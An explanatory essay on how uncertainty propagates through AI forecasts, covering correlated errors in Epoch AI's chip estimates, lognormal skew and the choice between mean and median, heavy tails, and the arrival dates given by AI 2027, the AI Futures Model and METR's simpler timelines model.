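Shared errors make Anthropic's spending rate less certain but its growth more certain. The 2.7-fold rise has a 90% interval of about 2.1 to 3.5 if the errors are independent, and 2.3 to 3.3 if their correlation is 0.5. Epoch AI needed the spending rate at the end of 2024, which lies between the two yearly averages. The choice of correlation hardly matters here, because the price per chip-hour and the pattern of growth within 2025 add more uncertainty. Full correlation or none would move the ends of Anthropic's interval of 145,000 to 298,000 H100e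 by 1% or 2%.

For Google's fleet, Epoch AI drew the numbers of Nvidia chips and TPUs independently and called this a simplification. It noted that one could argue for a positive correlation, because an error about Google's total purchases would affect both numbers in the same direction, or for a negative one, because money spent on one kind of chip is not available for the other. With no strong reason to prefer either, independence is a fair compromise. A correlation of 0.5 or -0.5 would move the ends of DeepMind's interval by about 1%.

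Correlated errors between companies' estimates could matter more than any of these. DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory have a combined median of about 2.58 million H100e. If the errors in the two estimates are independent, the total is uncertain by about 0.93 million either way, and a correlation of 0.5 raises this to 1.12 million. Some correlation is likely, because Epoch AI applied the same range of installation delays to both companies and had to guess how much of its computing each company uses for frontier AI.

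## Heavy tails and the choice between mean and median

The estimates so far give a median and a 90% interval. Anyone who has to pay for the outcome also needs the mean, or average outcome. For the B200 price, the mean was only slightly above the median, but the gap grows quickly as the input ranges widen.

### Why products are skewed

Suppose two independent inputs are each equally likely to be double or half an analyst's best guess. Their product has a 25% chance of being four times the product of the two guesses, a 50% chance of being equal to it, and a 25% chance of being one quarter of it. The high outcome is much further above the product of the guesses than the low outcome is below it, so the average is 1.56 times that product.

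A "best guess" may be a mean, a median or a mode, which is the most likely value. For independent lognormal inputs, multiplying the means gives the mean of the product and multiplying the modes gives its mode, just as with medians. An analyst who multiplies the mean of one input by the mode of another gets none of the three. With other distributions, multiplying best guesses can mislead even when they are all of the same kind. If five independent inputs are each equally likely to be anywhere from half to one and a half times their best guess, the product of the best guesses is the mean outcome, but about 62% of outcomes fall below it, and the most likely outcome is lower still.

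The gaps are easy to calculate for a lognormal. Romeo, Da Costa and Bardou, in *Broad distribution effects in sums of lognormal random variables*, give the standard formulas:

- mode = median × exp(−σ²)
- mean = median × exp(σ²/2)

On the logarithmic scale, the mean is therefore σ²/2 above the median. This is σ/2 standard deviations, so the mean is at percentile Φ(σ/2).

| 90% range, either side of the median | σ | Mode ÷ median | Mean ÷ median | Percentile of the mean |
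|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.25 | 0.94 | 1.03 | 55th |
| 3-fold | 0.67 | 0.64 | 1.25 | 63rd |
| 10-fold | 1.40 | 0.14 | 2.7 | 76th |
| 30-fold | 2.07 | 0.014 | 8.5 | 85th |
| 100-fold | 2.80 | 0.0004 | 50 | 92nd |
| 224-fold | 3.29 | 0.00002 | 224 | 95th |

The last row shows the threshold that came up in the debate over cautious regulation. With any more uncertainty, the average exceeds a "high case" set at the 95th percentile. Few estimates are that uncertain, but those that depend on long chains of factors, such as estimates of the number of alien civilisations, can be. The average exceeds a high case set at the 75th percentile at much lower uncertainty, once the 90% range is wider than about 9-fold either way.

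For DeepMind's chips, the mean is only about 4% above the median, so the choice hardly matters. It matters more for the $40 million estimate of GPT-4's training cost, which could be wrong by a factor of four. If $40 million is the median of a lognormal, the mean is about $57 million.

### Five years of uncertain growth

Growth forecasts quickly become skewed because they multiply the same uncertain factor many times. Suppose the 90% interval for yearly growth in the compute used in the largest training runs is 2-fold to 5-fold, and the unknown rate is the same every year. The 90% interval for growth over five years is then 32-fold (2⁵) to 3,125-fold (5⁵).

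1. The median yearly growth is √(2 × 5) ≈ 3.16-fold, so the median after five years is 3.16⁵ ≈ 316-fold.
2. The log spread for one year is ln(5 ÷ 3.16) ÷ 1.645 ≈ 0.279.
3. The same error recurs every year, so the spread after five years is 5 × 0.279 ≈ 1.39.
4. The mean is 316 × exp(1.39² ÷ 2), or about 830-fold.

The most likely value is only about 45-fold. All three numbers describe the same forecast, and a writer could call any of them the central estimate.

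If each year's growth is instead a new, independent draw, years of high and low growth partly cancel out, and the spread after five years is √5 × 0.279 ≈ 0.62.

| Link between the yearly rates | 90% interval | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same unknown rate every year | 32–3,125 | 316 | 830 |
| Correlation of 0.5 between years | 54–1,860 | 316 | 570 |
| New draw every year | 114–880 | 316 | 380 |

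Raising the average yearly growth, 3.29-fold, to the fifth power gives about 380, which is the correct mean only if the years are independent. A forecaster who expects growth to follow a persistent but unknown trend should average the five-year outcomes instead, and the few fastest trends raise that average greatly. Real growth probably has both a persistent trend and yearly fluctuations, so the middle row is a more sensible default than either extreme.

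Epoch AI's interval of 4-fold to 6-fold for past annual growth in training compute would give median growth of about 2,800-fold after five years and mean growth of about 3,400-fold. The mean and median are close because the interval is narrow. But the interval covers only uncertainty about the past trend, and a forecast also needs to allow for the trend changing.

Economic forecasts compound in the same way. Economists surveyed in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* gave a scenario of extremely rapid AI progress by 2030 an average probability of 14%. If that scenario produced the largest economies in a forecast, making them even larger would raise the mean without changing the median.

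### Which number suits which decision

In the growth example with one persistent rate, each of these numbers suits a different purpose:

- **Expected cost: the mean, 830-fold.** This is the right figure for a cost that rises in proportion to compute. If the cost rises more slowly, the analyst should calculate it in every draw and then average the costs.
- **A typical outcome: the median, 316-fold.**
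- **Capacity: an upper percentile.** If a missing unit of capacity costs nine times as much as a spare one, the best amount to build is the 90th percentile, about 1,880-fold.
- **A legal or physical limit: the probability of crossing it.** The chance of exceeding 1,000-fold is about 20%.

*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) explains that the mean minimises expected squared error, the median minimises expected absolute error, and an upper percentile is best when underestimates are penalised more heavily than overestimates. Forecasters therefore need to know in advance which number to report or how they will be scored.

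Gneiting used a simulated asset price and 100,000 daily forecasts to show that scores can favour useless forecasts when a forecaster reports the mean and the scores reward other numbers. A "statistician" who knew how the prices arose forecast their true mean each day, an "optimist" always forecast 5, and a "pessimist" always forecast 0.05. The pessimist narrowly beat the statistician on average absolute error, 0.96 to 0.97, and won easily on percentage error. The optimist won when the error was divided by the forecast instead of the outcome.

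An insurer needs to know both the mean loss, which helps set the premium, and the tail, which determines how much capital it must hold. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), losses from AI agents could become heavy-tailed, with rare disasters accounting for most of the expected loss. Insurers would then need larger capital buffers even if the expected loss stayed the same. If the tail were heavy enough, selling more policies would no longer spread the risk, because one loss could exceed all the others in the portfolio combined.

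Regulators disagree more about what to limit than about the arithmetic. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes basing thresholds for cyber and biological misuse on expected harm, which is the number of attempted attacks times the chance of success times the harm per success, summed over the different kinds of attack. This makes risks comparable, but multiplying the average inputs gives the average harm only if the inputs are independent. If the number of attacks and the harm per attack are each uncertain by a factor of three, and their logarithms have a correlation of 0.5, the true average is 25% higher than the product of the averages.

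California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define catastrophic risk partly by damage above $1 billion. Expected harm can't show how likely a model is to exceed that limit. A model that causes $100 million of damage every year has the same expected harm as one with a 5% yearly chance of causing $2 billion, but only the second can exceed the limit. Anterola and colleagues note that SB 53 counts damage from a single incident, while their cybercrime baseline is a yearly total. A regulator enforcing such a limit should ask for the probability of exceeding it as well as the expected harm.

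### Skewed forecasts about AI

AI revenue is a recent example. In the blog Planned Obsolescence, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in December 2026 (that month's revenue times 12). Her median was $110 billion, with a 20th percentile of $60 billion and an 80th percentile of $300 billion. She did not give a mean. A lognormal with the same median and the same ratio between those percentiles has a mean of about $170 billion. Fitting separate lognormals above and below the median reproduces all three of her numbers and gives a mean of about $230 billion.

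In the second version, outcomes above $300 billion account for over 60% of the mean. Cotra's forecast contains no numbers for that range, so the shape of the fitted curve determines most of the mean. An investor who wants to use the mean should also ask the forecaster for a 95th or 99th percentile.

Cotra also forecast the length of the longest task an AI system could complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The median was 24 hours. The 80th percentile was too long for METR, which runs the tests, to measure accurately, though Cotra guessed about 40 hours. The median is still usable here because it depends only on how many outcomes are higher, while a mean requires a value for every outcome. Forecast dates have a similar problem when some of the probability falls on "never".

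Estimates of harm can be even more skewed. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of AI-assisted attacks. For the model of ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms, nine human experts estimated how AI would change the number of attackers, the frequency and success of attacks, and the damage. The team combined these estimates by Monte Carlo simulation, and the mean risk was above the 75th percentile. In a lognormal distribution, this happens only if the 90% range extends more than 9-fold above and below the median.

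For the other eight risk models, language models simulating experts estimated AI's effect. In two of these risk models, espionage and ransomware against large firms, current AI appeared to reduce the expected damage. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the language models' predictions that current tools would hinder attackers, and partly to their intervals, which were often narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline ones. Narrowing a lognormal's 90% range from a factor of 10 either side of the median to a factor of 3 cuts its mean by 53%, even with the same median. Mean risk can therefore appear to fall only because the estimates have a narrower range.

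Damage per attack probably has its own heavy tail, and Murray and colleagues doubt that experts can account for it intuitively when giving a mean and an interval. They suggest modelling the extremes separately and advise against using their exact figures for decisions yet.

A best estimate may also differ from both the mean and the median of a distribution that someone later builds from its interval. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* puts the total at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Entering that interval in Squiggle gives a lognormal with a median of $316 billion and a mean of $404 billion, both below the published estimate. GovAI's figure is a sum of three costs, so it is less likely to be strongly skewed than a product would be.

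### Unstable averages and impossible results

A simulation with 10,000 draws usually estimates the median reliably, but it may estimate the mean poorly. For a lognormal distribution, the standard error of the simulated mean, as a share of the true mean, is √(exp(σ²) − 1) ÷ √n, where σ is the standard deviation of the variable's natural logarithm and n is the number of draws.

| 90% range, either side of the median | Error of the median, 10,000 draws | Error of the mean, 10,000 draws | Part of the mean from the top 1% of outcomes |
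|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 0.8% | 0.7% | 5% |
| 10-fold | 1.8% | 2.5% | 18% |
| 100-fold | 3.5% | 50% | 68% |

Romeo and colleagues, who studied electric currents through very thin barriers, explain the instability. In a broad lognormal, a few of the largest values dominate the sum. Most simulations contain too few of these values, so their means are too low, while an occasional simulation gives a mean that is far too high. With a 100-fold range, reducing the standard error to 10% would take about 250,000 draws. Repeating the simulation with a different random seed is an easy test, though several runs can agree and all be too low.

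The mean can often be calculated without simulation, because the mean of a sum is always the sum of the means, and the mean of a product of independent inputs is the product of their means. Percentiles of sums are harder to calculate. Keelin, Chrisman and Savage (2019) report in *The Metalog Distributions and Extremely Accurate Sums of Lognormals in Closed Form* that no exact formula is known for the distribution of a sum of lognormals. They tried simulations with 50 million draws for each case before settling on a numerical method that was about 100 times more accurate.

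Heavy tails also assign probability to impossible outcomes. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. A run 1,000 times as large, lasting 90 days at 30% utilisation, would need about 108 million H100e. With GB200 chips, it would draw roughly 90 gigawatts, nearly all the AI power capacity that Epoch AI expected in 2030. More efficient chips would allow larger runs, but the growth example puts 20% of its probability beyond 1,000-fold and has no upper limit. Money also limits the size of a run, since a company can spend only what it can earn, borrow or raise.

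An analyst who accepts 1,000-fold as a limit can apply it in two ways:

| Treatment of draws above 1,000-fold | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Keep them | 316 | 830 |
| Replace them with 1,000 | 316 | 440 |
| Discard them and draw again | 220 | 300 |

Capping draws at the limit makes sense if growth would continue until it reached the limit and then stop. Discarding the draws above the limit assumes that the limit makes rapid growth less likely from the start, and doing so also lowers the median. Either choice can be reasonable, but the report should state which one it uses, because the choice changes the mean more than most of the inputs could. If the limit is uncertain, it should have its own distribution.

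Cutting off the tail without such a reason is a mistake. In the growth example, discarding the top 1% of draws as "outliers" lowers the mean by 17%.

### The dispute between Taleb and Ioannidis

Some statisticians argue that forecasting a heavy-tailed quantity with a single number is worse than useless. The best-known dispute about this concerned COVID-19. The International Institute of Forecasters' *Learning from the positions of Nassim N. Taleb and John P. Ioannidis* (2020) recounts how the institute arranged for the two men to publish their positions at the same time and then reply to each other in its journal.

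In *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) began with a lognormal distribution (σ of about 2) in which 85% of outcomes fall below the mean and half fall below 13% of the mean. They argued that pandemics are worse, because the chance of more than x deaths falls only as a power of x, x^(−α), with a smaller α giving a heavier tail. If α is 1 or less, the theoretical mean is infinite and the sample average does not converge, however much data is collected.

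For α between 1 and 2, the mean exists but may take an impractical amount of data to estimate. Taleb and colleagues wrote that with α near 1.13, an average needs about 10¹⁴ observations to be as reliable as an average of 30 draws from a bell curve. They treat anything with an α up to 2.5 as unforecastable in practice, a rule that Cirillo repeats in a section of *Forecasting* (2020). Cirillo and Taleb had earlier analyzed 72 epidemics and found an α below 1. They concluded that governments should act early against such risks instead of waiting for better forecasts.

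Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner (2020), in *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*, agreed that the forecasts had failed but blamed poor data, wrong assumptions and too little checking. One model predicted over 23,000 deaths in Georgia within a month of the state's reopening, but 896 people died. Ioannidis and colleagues said Taleb was attacking a straw man, because serious modellers would never summarise a skewed distribution with one number. They also objected that the 72 epidemics were famous ones from the extreme end of all outbreaks. Taleb and colleagues replied that the study covered only epidemics with more than 1,000 deaths, that the method uses extremes on purpose, and that random subsets of 30 epidemics gave similar values of α.

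Ioannidis and colleagues cite a forecast that mad cow disease would kill between 50 and 150,000 people in Britain. The actual toll was near the low end. If that range were the 90% interval of a lognormal distribution, the median would be about 2,700 deaths and the mean about 53,000, so the same forecast could look fairly moderate or alarmist depending on which number people remembered.

Ioannidis and colleagues accepted that planning for extremes is sensible early in a pandemic, when little is known, and admitted that one of their own forecasts had failed. In the journal version, they added that when a model raises a number to an uncertain power, small errors can become large ones and nobody can fix this. But they wanted extreme harms from lockdowns to get the same attention, and asked which improbable event a government should prepare for, since no single worst case exists.

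Taleb and colleagues limited their call for precaution to risks that multiply and threaten whole systems, and accepted that lockdowns can do lasting damage. They also granted that the tail exponent and the probability of exceeding a given level can be forecast. But they considered that probability inadequate for managing risk, because it leaves out how far the outcome might exceed the level. Insurers instead use the average loss beyond a threshold. However, Gneiting notes that if forecasters report only this average, no scoring rule makes honest reporting their best strategy.

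The statistician Andrew Gelman sided mostly with Taleb in *(Some) forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (2020), writing that "point forecasts are close to useless, and distributional forecasts are really hard".

Taleb and colleagues showed that a well-behaved distribution for a growth rate can produce an intractable one for the quantity that grows, and their warning applies directly to AI compute. In the five-year example, if the yearly rate keeps the same median and 90% interval but its logarithm follows a curve with exponentially declining tails instead of a bell curve, the five-year result has a power-law tail with an α of almost exactly 1.

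| Distribution of the growth rate's logarithm | Mean, no limit | Mean, capped at 10,000-fold | Mean, capped at 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | 830 | 780 | 440 |
| Exponential tails | 31,000 | 780 | 420 |

Both versions have the same 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, but without a limit one mean is 37 times the other. Over six years, the second version's mean would be infinite. No realistic amount of past data on AI growth could show which tail is right. A limit on power or money makes the two means nearly equal, so an analyst who must forecast expected compute several years ahead should spend more effort justifying the limit than choosing the distribution.

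## Arrival dates

A forecast of an arrival date estimates how long growth will take to reach a fixed size, whereas the five-year example in the previous section estimated how large training compute will be after a fixed time. Calculating an arrival date means dividing by the uncertain growth rate, so a low rate delays the date much more than a high rate brings it forward.

### A waiting time from a gap and a growth rate

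At a steady rate of growth,

waiting time in years = ln(gap) ÷ ln(yearly growth)

The gap is the required amount divided by today's amount. Suppose a capability needs 100 to 10,000 times the compute of today's largest training run, and the compute used in the largest run grows 2-fold to 5-fold a year. Both ranges are 90% intervals of independent lognormal distributions.

1. The medians are a 1,000-fold gap and 3.16-fold growth, which give ln(1,000) ÷ ln(3.16) = 6 years.
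2. The stacked range runs from ln(100) ÷ ln(5) = 2.9 years to ln(10,000) ÷ ln(2) = 13.3 years.
3. For the propagated distribution, note that the event arrives within t years if t × ln(growth) exceeds ln(gap). Both logarithms follow bell curves, so their difference does too. The logarithm of the gap has a mean of 6.91 and a spread of 1.40, and the logarithm of growth has a mean of 1.151 and a spread of 0.279. Therefore

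chance of arrival within t years = Φ((1.151t − 6.91) ÷ √(1.40² + 0.279²t²))

This chance reaches 5% at about 3.6 years and 95% at 10.7 years. The stacked range would contain the true waiting time about 97% of the time.

The propagated interval extends 2.4 years below the median and 4.7 years above it. Errors in the gap are not the reason, since at median growth each extra factor of ten adds the same two years. The growth rate causes the skew:

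| Yearly growth | Wait for a 1,000-fold increase |
|---|---|
| 5-fold | 4.3 years |
| 3.16-fold | 6 years |
| 2-fold | 10 years |
| 1.5-fold | 17 years |
| 1.1-fold | 72 years |
| None | never |

The waiting time in this example has no theoretical average, because growth can come arbitrarily close to zero, but a simulation will usually print an average of about 6.4 years. In about 2 draws in 100,000, compute shrinks and the arrival never happens. The formula gives these draws negative waiting times, so code that sorts the results will place them among the earliest arrivals.

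Two in 100,000 is also far too low a probability for "never" in most real forecasts. Growth could stop for reasons that past growth rates don't reveal, such as a ban, or the assumed route might not lead to the capability. An analyst should give "never" its own probability. If it is 10%, the median rises only to 6.3 years, but the 90% interval has no upper end, because the 95th percentile is "never". A clear report states the 10% separately, then gives the dates that apply if the event happens.

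### Stages, requirements and routes

Many forecasts have several parts, and the way the parts fit together determines how to combine their dates.

When one stage must finish before the next begins, their durations add. For three independent stages, each with a median of two years and a 90% range of one to four, adding the low ends and the high ends gives a range of 3 to 12 years. Combining the full distributions gives a 90% range of about 4.2 to 9.6 years, with a median of 6.4. That median is higher than the sum of the three medians, six years, because each duration is skewed toward longer times. The most likely length of each stage is 1.7 years, so a scenario in which every stage takes that long finishes in five years, but the chance of finishing that quickly is about one in six.

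When several requirements must all be met and work on them runs in parallel, the latest one sets the date. When any one of several routes is enough, the earliest does. Suppose there are three events, each with an even chance of happening by 2030:

| What the outcome needs | Independent events | Events that always occur together |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 12.5% | 50% |
| Any one | 87.5% | 50% |

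In each draw of a simulation, the analyst samples all three dates and keeps the latest if all are needed, or the earliest if one is enough. If all three dates follow the six-year example independently, the median wait is 7.8 years when all are needed and 4.6 years when one is enough. A forecast will therefore be too early if it overlooks a requirement and too late if it overlooks a route. Correlation between the dates reduces both errors, which is why the table needs its last column.

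### Forecasts anchored to the brain

Early quantitative models used biology to estimate how much computation advanced AI would require. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report estimated how much computation it would take to train something like a human brain, then projected when AI developers would have that much "effective compute", meaning training compute scaled up to reflect better algorithms. The report's median date for AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution was 2050.

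Tom Davidson's 2023 model kept the brain-based requirement and added a feedback loop, in which AI speeds up progress by automating part of AI research. With Davidson's settings, it gave 2040 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost everything people can. Compute and algorithms have both improved faster than Davidson expected. With the same equations and newer data, the model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s, about a decade earlier.

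### The AI 2027 timelines forecast

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described how superhuman AI might arrive in the year they thought most likely, although their medians were later. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) supplied the calculations in *Timelines Forecast*, which forecast when the first "superhuman coder" would arrive. This is an AI that could use 5% of a company's compute to run 30 times as many agents as the company has research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the best engineer.

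Their first method extrapolates the time horizon measured by METR, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI can complete at a given success rate. Eli Lifland's inputs, with 80% ranges, were:

| Input | Median | 80% range |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon at 80% success, March 2025 | 15 minutes | fixed |
| Horizon needed | 10 years | 1 month–1,200 years |
| Time for the horizon to double | 4.5 months | 2.5–9 months |
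| Extra time to become fast and cheap enough | 4 months | 0.5–30 months |
| Lead of companies' internal models over public ones | 1.2 months | 0.25–6 months |

As a 90% range, the doubling time would be about 2.1 to 10.8 months.

Lifland also gave a 45% chance that the doubling time would stay constant, 45% that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before ("superexponential" growth), and 10% that each would take 10% more. Nikola Jurkovic's probabilities were similar, but his required horizon was only 1.5 months. The effect of the curve is easy to calculate. With a 4.5-month doubling time, 2,000 working hours a year and no help from AI in the research, the horizon reaches the required length after:

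| Horizon needed | Doublings slow down | Constant | Doublings speed up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 5.4 years | 3.5 years | 2.4 years |
| 10 years | 14 years | 6.1 years | 3.1 years |
| 1,200 years | 30 years | 8.7 years | 3.4 years |

The required horizon is uncertain by a factor of over 14,000, but this changes the date in the last column by only a year. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the doublings add up to at most 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months, however many there are. The projected horizon therefore becomes infinite at the end of 2028, so no requirement can delay arrival beyond that. The doubling time affects the date under every curve. With a ten-year requirement and a constant doubling time, the 80% range for the doubling time alone puts arrival between 3.4 and 12.2 years away.

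The second method adds stages. It starts when AI reaches a score of 1.5 on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, which Lifland and Jurkovic took as roughly the level of the best human. Lifland's 80% range for that date was September 2025 to January 2031. Seven gaps then separate this AI from a superhuman coder. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, provided a second set of estimates:

| Gap, in months at the 2024 pace of progress | Lifland, median (80% range) | FutureSearch, median |
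|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | 18 (2–144) | 12.7 |
| Complex codebases | 3 (0.5–18) | 11 |
| Working without supplied feedback | 6 (0.8–45) | 18.3 |
| Several projects at once | 1.4 (0.5–4) | 2 |
| Specialised skills | 1.7 (0.5–6) | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 (1–48) | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 (1–30) | 14.7 |
| Sum of the column | 42.5 (6.3–295) | 74.6 |

The last row would be the actual median and 80% range only if all the gaps were long or short together. Lifland and Jurkovic drew them with a positive correlation, since an AI that struggles with one gap will probably struggle with others. If the correlation is less than perfect, the low end is higher than the row shows and the median is above 42.5 months.

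The simulation then shortens these times because AI speeds up AI research along the way, but a programming error exaggerated this effect. If AI multiplies the pace of progress by 1.1 today and by 8.5 at the end, the intended multiplier halfway is 1.87, which comes from interpolating geometrically between the excesses over 1 (0.1 and 7.5). The code interpolated between the multipliers themselves and got 3.06. Correcting the error makes the median about nine months later, a bigger change than most of the seven gaps contribute.

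| Superhuman coder, median (80% interval) | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizons, April 2025 | 2027 (2025–2039) | 2027 (2025–2033) | none |
| Benchmarks and gaps, April 2025 | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025–2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| Overall judgement, April 2025 | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026–2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |
| Time horizons, May 2025 | 2029 (2026–2052) | none | none |
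| Benchmarks and gaps, May 2025 | 2030 (2026–2095) | none | none |

The May rows are the last dates from these two models before a new model replaced them.

### The argument over superexponential growth

titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, objected that the models had very little empirical support, and wrote that most of the objections also applied to the May version. The main target was the superexponential curve. No data supported that particular formula, titotal argued, and other accelerating curves would fit the past equally well while giving different dates. *The practical value of flawed models* agrees that the curve was suspicious and describes setting its probability to about zero in the code.

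Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo accepted several corrections, including that a graph they had publicised did not represent the model's typical path, and paid titotal a $500 bounty. They kept the superexponential curve, arguing that someone who can do a 100-year task needs little extra skill to do a 1,000-year one, while going from one-day to ten-day tasks may be hard. They conceded that the exact formula was fairly arbitrary. Without any built-in superexponential growth, the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell substantially but stayed above 10%, partly because automated research still accelerated progress.

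Their other argument is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, so the trend must reach infinity at some point. A reader replied in the comments on AI Futures Project's blog that no human career includes more than about ten years of uninterrupted programming. An AI with a ten-year horizon would already be superhuman, and an exponential trend can reach ten years, so the trend need not become infinite before the milestone arrives. But neither this reply nor the few years of measurements available in 2025 could establish whether doublings would keep taking equally long. Lifland's 45% was therefore a judgement about theory, and much of the forecast depended on it.

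### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025, AI Futures Project replaced both methods with one model. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI that could replace a leading company's entire coding staff. The calculation runs forward in small steps of time:

1. Project the leading company's compute and research staff.
2. Calculate its research output from human labour, AI labour and the compute available for experiments.
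3. Convert that output into more efficient software, with diminishing returns as ideas get harder to find.
4. Multiply software efficiency by training compute to get effective compute, and read off the time horizon.
5. Add the coding work that the improved AI can do, and return to step 2.

The Automated Coder arrives when the horizon passes a required length. Running the model many times with different parameters gives a distribution of arrival dates. The modellers correlated the parameters that control how quickly AI improves at coding with those for "research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. Simulations with early arrival dates therefore tend to have rapid progress afterwards. In 17% of all simulations, research taste alone would accelerate progress after full automation at least as strongly as in the AI 2027 model. The share is 35% among simulations that reach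 a superhuman coder in 2027.

Lifland's parameters gave a median of late 2030 and a 90th percentile of 2062. After allowing for unknown errors in the model and possible shortages of training data, Lifland's own 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles were mid-2027, mid-2032 and 2085. With every parameter at its median, the new model reached a superhuman coder in December 2031, compared with January 2027 for the old time-horizon model with superexponential growth. AI Futures Project traced the five years of delay to these changes:

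| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Less acceleration from AI before it fully automates coding | 2 years |
| Slower projected growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
| Experiments need compute as well as labour | 1 year |
| New parameter estimates, mainly for the time horizon | 1 year |

About three of the five years came from changes to the model's structure, which no input range in the old model could have covered. The old simulation drew thousands of values for the doubling time but always assumed that software research has no diminishing returns.

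The dates still depended heavily on the growth curve. With Kokotajlo's parameters, an Automated Coder arrived in 2029 if time horizons grew superexponentially and in 2034 if they grew exponentially. Exponential growth with a faster doubling time of about four months gave 2030. The dates also remained skewed, and the formula was not the only reason. AI Futures Project explained that in a slow draw, the wait extends into years when compute and staff are also growing more slowly, which delays arrival further. In the opening example, if growth falls from 3.16-fold to 1.5-fold after five years, the six-year wait becomes 7.8 years.

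### METR's simpler model

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. A single one, for how much harder or easier each doubling of the time horizon becomes, could move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049, according to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, published in February 2026. METR's alternative has eight parameters and doesn't use time horizons. It predicts the fraction f of AI research and development tasks that AI can do:

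- f = logistic(v × ln(C × S ÷ E))
- rate of increase of S = (L ÷ (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

C is compute, S is software efficiency and L is human labour. E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v sets how quickly automation increases as AI improves. The logistic function turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. People work only on the tasks that AI can't do, so if AI does 75% of all tasks, each remaining task gets four times as much human labour. The exponents α and ζ set the returns to labour and compute, and a higher β makes further software improvements harder to find.

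| Input | Range or assumption |
|---|---|
| Share of tasks automated in January 2026 | 25%–50% |
| Slowness of automation, 1/v | 1.5–4.2 |
| Diminishing returns in software, β | 0.3–1 |
| Total returns, α + ζ | 0.8–1 |
| Labour's part of those returns | 12%–35% |
| Growth of software efficiency in January 2026 | 5-fold a year |
| Growth of compute | 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then slowing |
| Growth of human labour | 2-fold a year until 2029, then 10% a year |

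METR drew the uncertain inputs independently from triangular distributions, so no input can fall outside its range. The median date for 99% automation is 2032. METR gives no percentiles around this median, but most of the 40 simulated paths it plots reach 99% by the early to mid-2030s.

The waiting-time formula comes close to this median. Take the middle of the first two ranges, 37.5% automation and a 1/v of 2.85.

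1. On the logistic scale, a share f has the value ln(f ÷ (1 − f)), which is −0.51 for 37.5% and 4.60 for 99%.
2. The difference, 5.11, times 2.85 is 14.6. This is the logarithm of the gap, so effective compute must grow about 2 million-fold.
3. Effective compute is growing 5 × 2.6 = 13-fold a year, and ln(13) is 2.565.
4. The wait is 14.6 ÷ 2.565, or 5.7 years, which ends in the autumn of 2031.

The full model includes both faster research from automation and slower input growth after 2029, and these largely offset each other in the middle of the distribution. Stacking the two ranges in the same calculation gives dates from 2028 to 2035. In its sensitivity analysis, METR found that β and 1/v matter most. Setting β to 0.9 gives 2034, and the median date reaches 2036 only if 1/v is above 3.6. METR concluded that dates after 2036 would need both a high β and a high 1/v.

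Most of the model's stability comes from its assumptions. METR ruled out superexponential growth in capability, which causes the AI Futures Model's widest swings, and called that choice deliberately conservative. The choice of 99% also matters, since by the same hand calculation AI reaches 90% automation in early 2029 and 99.9% in 2034. It never reaches 100%, because the logistic curve only approaches that value. In the AI Futures Model, the curve levels off at 105%, which makes full automation possible, though METR calls that number somewhat arbitrary.

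### How the dates moved in 2026

In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had shortened their estimates of how long the time horizon currently takes to double, from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon required for the Automated Coder from three years to one, which removes only 1.6 doublings, or about six months if the doubling time stays at four months.

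By August, the forecasters wanted to depend less on time horizons. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added forecasts based on AI companies' revenue and on coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers work with AI. Each forecaster chose weights for the three methods and combined them in a mixture. A simplified version of the uplift method needs three inputs. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20, and the doubling time of (uplift − 1) at five months. At that rate, (uplift − 1) takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, to grow from 1 to 19, which puts the arrival of an Automated Coder in May 2028.

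| Input changed | Resulting date |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Current uplift 1.04, Kokotajlo's approximate lower bound | April 2030 |
| Current uplift 4, from a survey of Anthropic's staff | September 2027 |
| Doubling time 3.5 months, from adjusted survey data | November 2027 |
| Automated Coder at 32, from the full model | September 2028 |

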